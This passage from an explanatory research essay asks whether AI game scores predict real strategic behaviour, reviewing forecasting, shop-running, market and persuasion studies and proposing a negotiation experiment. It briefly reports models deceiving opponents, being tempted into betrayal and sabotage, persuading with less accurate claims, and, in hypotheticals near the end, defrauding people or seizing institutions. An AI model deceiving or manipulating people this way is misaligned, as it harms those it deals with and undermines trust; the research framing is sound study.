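(The paper's summary puts the best investor at about 60%, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.)

The leading models clearly beat the managers. Their lead over the best investor is less certain, since a gap as large as Gemini's would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and Gemini was the best of 19 models. The managers were also at a disadvantage because their combined ranking came from hundreds of people with different standards, while each model judged all the pairs itself.

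Success at picking winners depended heavily on one project, which raised $481,926, or about 41% of the top five's total. The five projects that the managers collectively ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects, using only the models. The models' rankings in the two tests correlated at 0.54, so the ability to forecast these results is at least moderately stable.

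They also checked how well models' scores on existing tests, none of them games, predicted forecasting accuracy. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, correlated at about 0.57 with accuracy, compared with 0.30 for a coding test and 0.20 for MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge. With 19 models, the 95% interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.16 to 0.81, and the other two intervals overlap it. Still, this is one of the few cases in which anyone has checked a test score against later real-world results, and the score came from a separate test.

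A good result in the tournament shows that a model can judge which plan will appeal to people. This skill would help it plan but would not be enough to win a negotiation. The forecasters had to predict what backers would like, but the backers never responded to the forecasts and nobody tried to fool the forecasters, so the tournament does not measure strategic knowledge as such.

Gemini came first, GPT was close behind, and the Claude models were near the bottom, roughly the reverse of the order in the nuclear games. The two studies used different versions of all three, so the reversal doesn't show that success in one setting predicts failure in the other. Among models also tested elsewhere, GPT-5 did well both here and against students in PieArena's property negotiation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser in LieCraft but forecast far less accurately here than Gemini 2.5 Pro.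 Two models are too few to establish whether performance in one setting predicts performance in another.

### Shops, markets and voters

Agents that handle real money deal with people who respond to them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers by message. The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In LieCraft, the same model was the most successful of 12 at deceiving opponents when it chose to deceive them, but it did not bargain hard in the shop, perhaps because it was inclined to please its customers. Those customers worked for its developer and enjoyed testing it, so an ordinary shop might have been easier to run.

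Most larger experiments with trading agents have no human participants. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents search, negotiate and pay on behalf of imaginary customers and businesses. It leaves markets that mix people and agents to later work.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses AI agents to repeat a 2011 laboratory experiment in which sellers know more than buyers, so the agents can be compared with people. About 50% to 60% of the human sellers took part in the market, and they shared the trade fairly evenly. AI agents took part almost all the time, but their trade went to far fewer sellers. Only the human sellers were paid a small sum for staying out, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a market of AI agents could be a misleading model of a market of people.

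Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people much more thoroughly. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was not reliably more persuasive than people.

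*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more so. A developer who tests a model before someone else retrains it could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive it might later be. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

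These experiments measure persuasion, one component of strategic knowledge, directly on people, which no rating among models does. However, they mostly record opinions just after a conversation, and it is easier to change someone's stated view of a policy than to get them to hand over money or a password. Nobody appears to have run the same 19 models through a tournament of strategy games to test whether the game results predict persuasion.

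### What games predict about people

Economists have asked a similar question about human players for years. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, had people play several laboratory games about sharing, trust and cooperation. They then compared the players' choices with how those people responded to real opportunities to help or give, and with their own reports of past behavior. Choices in the games explained little of either.

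Games can predict real behavior better when they resemble the situation of interest. *A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) studied Brazilian fishers who share the same waters. Those who cooperated more in a laboratory game also used nets and traps that let more of the smaller catch escape. Both the game and the fishing required them to give something up to benefit a group.

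These games measure people's inclinations rather than their skill, so Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's result gives more reason to doubt scores for honesty or cooperation than ratings for skill. Someone who gives nothing in the laboratory may still give generously to a neighbour, whereas an inability to follow an argument will probably show up in both settings.

*Fig*, which cites their study, also tested whether behaviour in some games predicts behaviour in others. Its researchers altered games to tempt models into behaviour such as betrayal and sabotage, then tried to forecast how often five models would attempt it in 16 games they had set aside. They scored the forecasts by average squared error, so lower scores are better. Guessing the average rate for each behaviour scored 0.214. The best method scored 0.197, with a 95% interval from 0.150 to 0.246, and most of the other methods did worse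 than guessing the average. If behaviour in some games barely helps to predict behaviour in others, predicting behaviour in an office or a ministry should be harder still.

### The missing study

To find out whether whole-game scores predict strategic behaviour, researchers would need to run the same models through games, separate tests and a realistic task, such as negotiating with people.

Researchers would fix the version of each model and the software around it. The models would play Diplomacy and Werewolf, with separate ratings for the two sides in Werewolf, and take tests of planning, theory of mind, persuasion and general knowledge. The researchers would publish all these scores and the formula for combining them before collecting any results from the realistic task. Csaszar and colleagues registered their forecasts in this way.

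Each model would then negotiate with 100 paid volunteers over something of real value, such as the price of goods the volunteers could keep. Some volunteers would face another person instead, to provide a human baseline and keep volunteers unsure whether they faced a model. The main outcome would be the share of the available gain that the model won. Afterwards, the volunteers would say what they believed about the other side's limits and alternatives. The researchers would have set these themselves, so they could measure how far the model had misled each person, even if everything it said was true.

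Half the sessions would use plain instructions, to indicate the model's propensity, and half would tell it to get the best deal it could, to indicate its capability. A few sessions could add a deadline or announce a test, since each changed models' behaviour in the crisis studies.

The analysis would predict each model's result *Y* from

Y = a + Σ b_k·T_k + Σ c_jk·T_j·T_k + g·G + e,

where the *T*s are the four separate scores, the products allow skills to reinforce one another, *G* is the game score and *e* is error. The question is whether *g* is different from zero and, more importantly, whether including *G* gives better predictions for models that the researchers left out when fitting the formula. They should leave out one developer's models at a time, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

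Four scores and their six products make ten controls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4 between the game score and the outcome, the study would need about

((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.424)² + 3 + 10 ≈ 57 models,

where 0.424 is the transformed value of 0.4. With Game Arena's 39 models, it could reliably detect only a partial correlation of about 0.5 or more. The 57 models would require 5,700 negotiations. At an average payment of $20, the volunteers would cost $114,000, far less than Game Arena's $1.4 million for games.

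### Why researchers cannot use real harm as the outcome

A negotiation over household goods is much less serious than a coup or a sabotaged safety review. Researchers can't just wait for more serious outcomes, because severe harm should be rare. If a model caused it once in 10,000 sessions on average, an experiment with 5,700 sessions would have a 57% chance of producing no cases. Payne notes the same difficulty with the nuclear taboo, since eighty years without nuclear use in a great-power crisis may reflect a strong norm or good luck.

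Harm from strategy is also hard to recognise. A crowdfunding campaign's result is easy to measure because it has a closing date and a total, but a committee that votes the way a model tried to make it vote might have done so anyway. The people a model deceives most successfully don't know they have anything to report. A record of known incidents would therefore overrepresent clumsy attempts, and a test might predict that record well by measuring clumsiness.

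Researchers could settle some of these questions by deliberately provoking the harm, but they would have to let a model defraud people or turn colleagues against one another without their consent. Asking for consent changes the behaviour under study, because volunteers who expect a trick are harder to fool. Researchers can limit the losses, use invented secrets and explain everything afterwards, but they can't apply these safeguards when a model is trying to take control of an institution.
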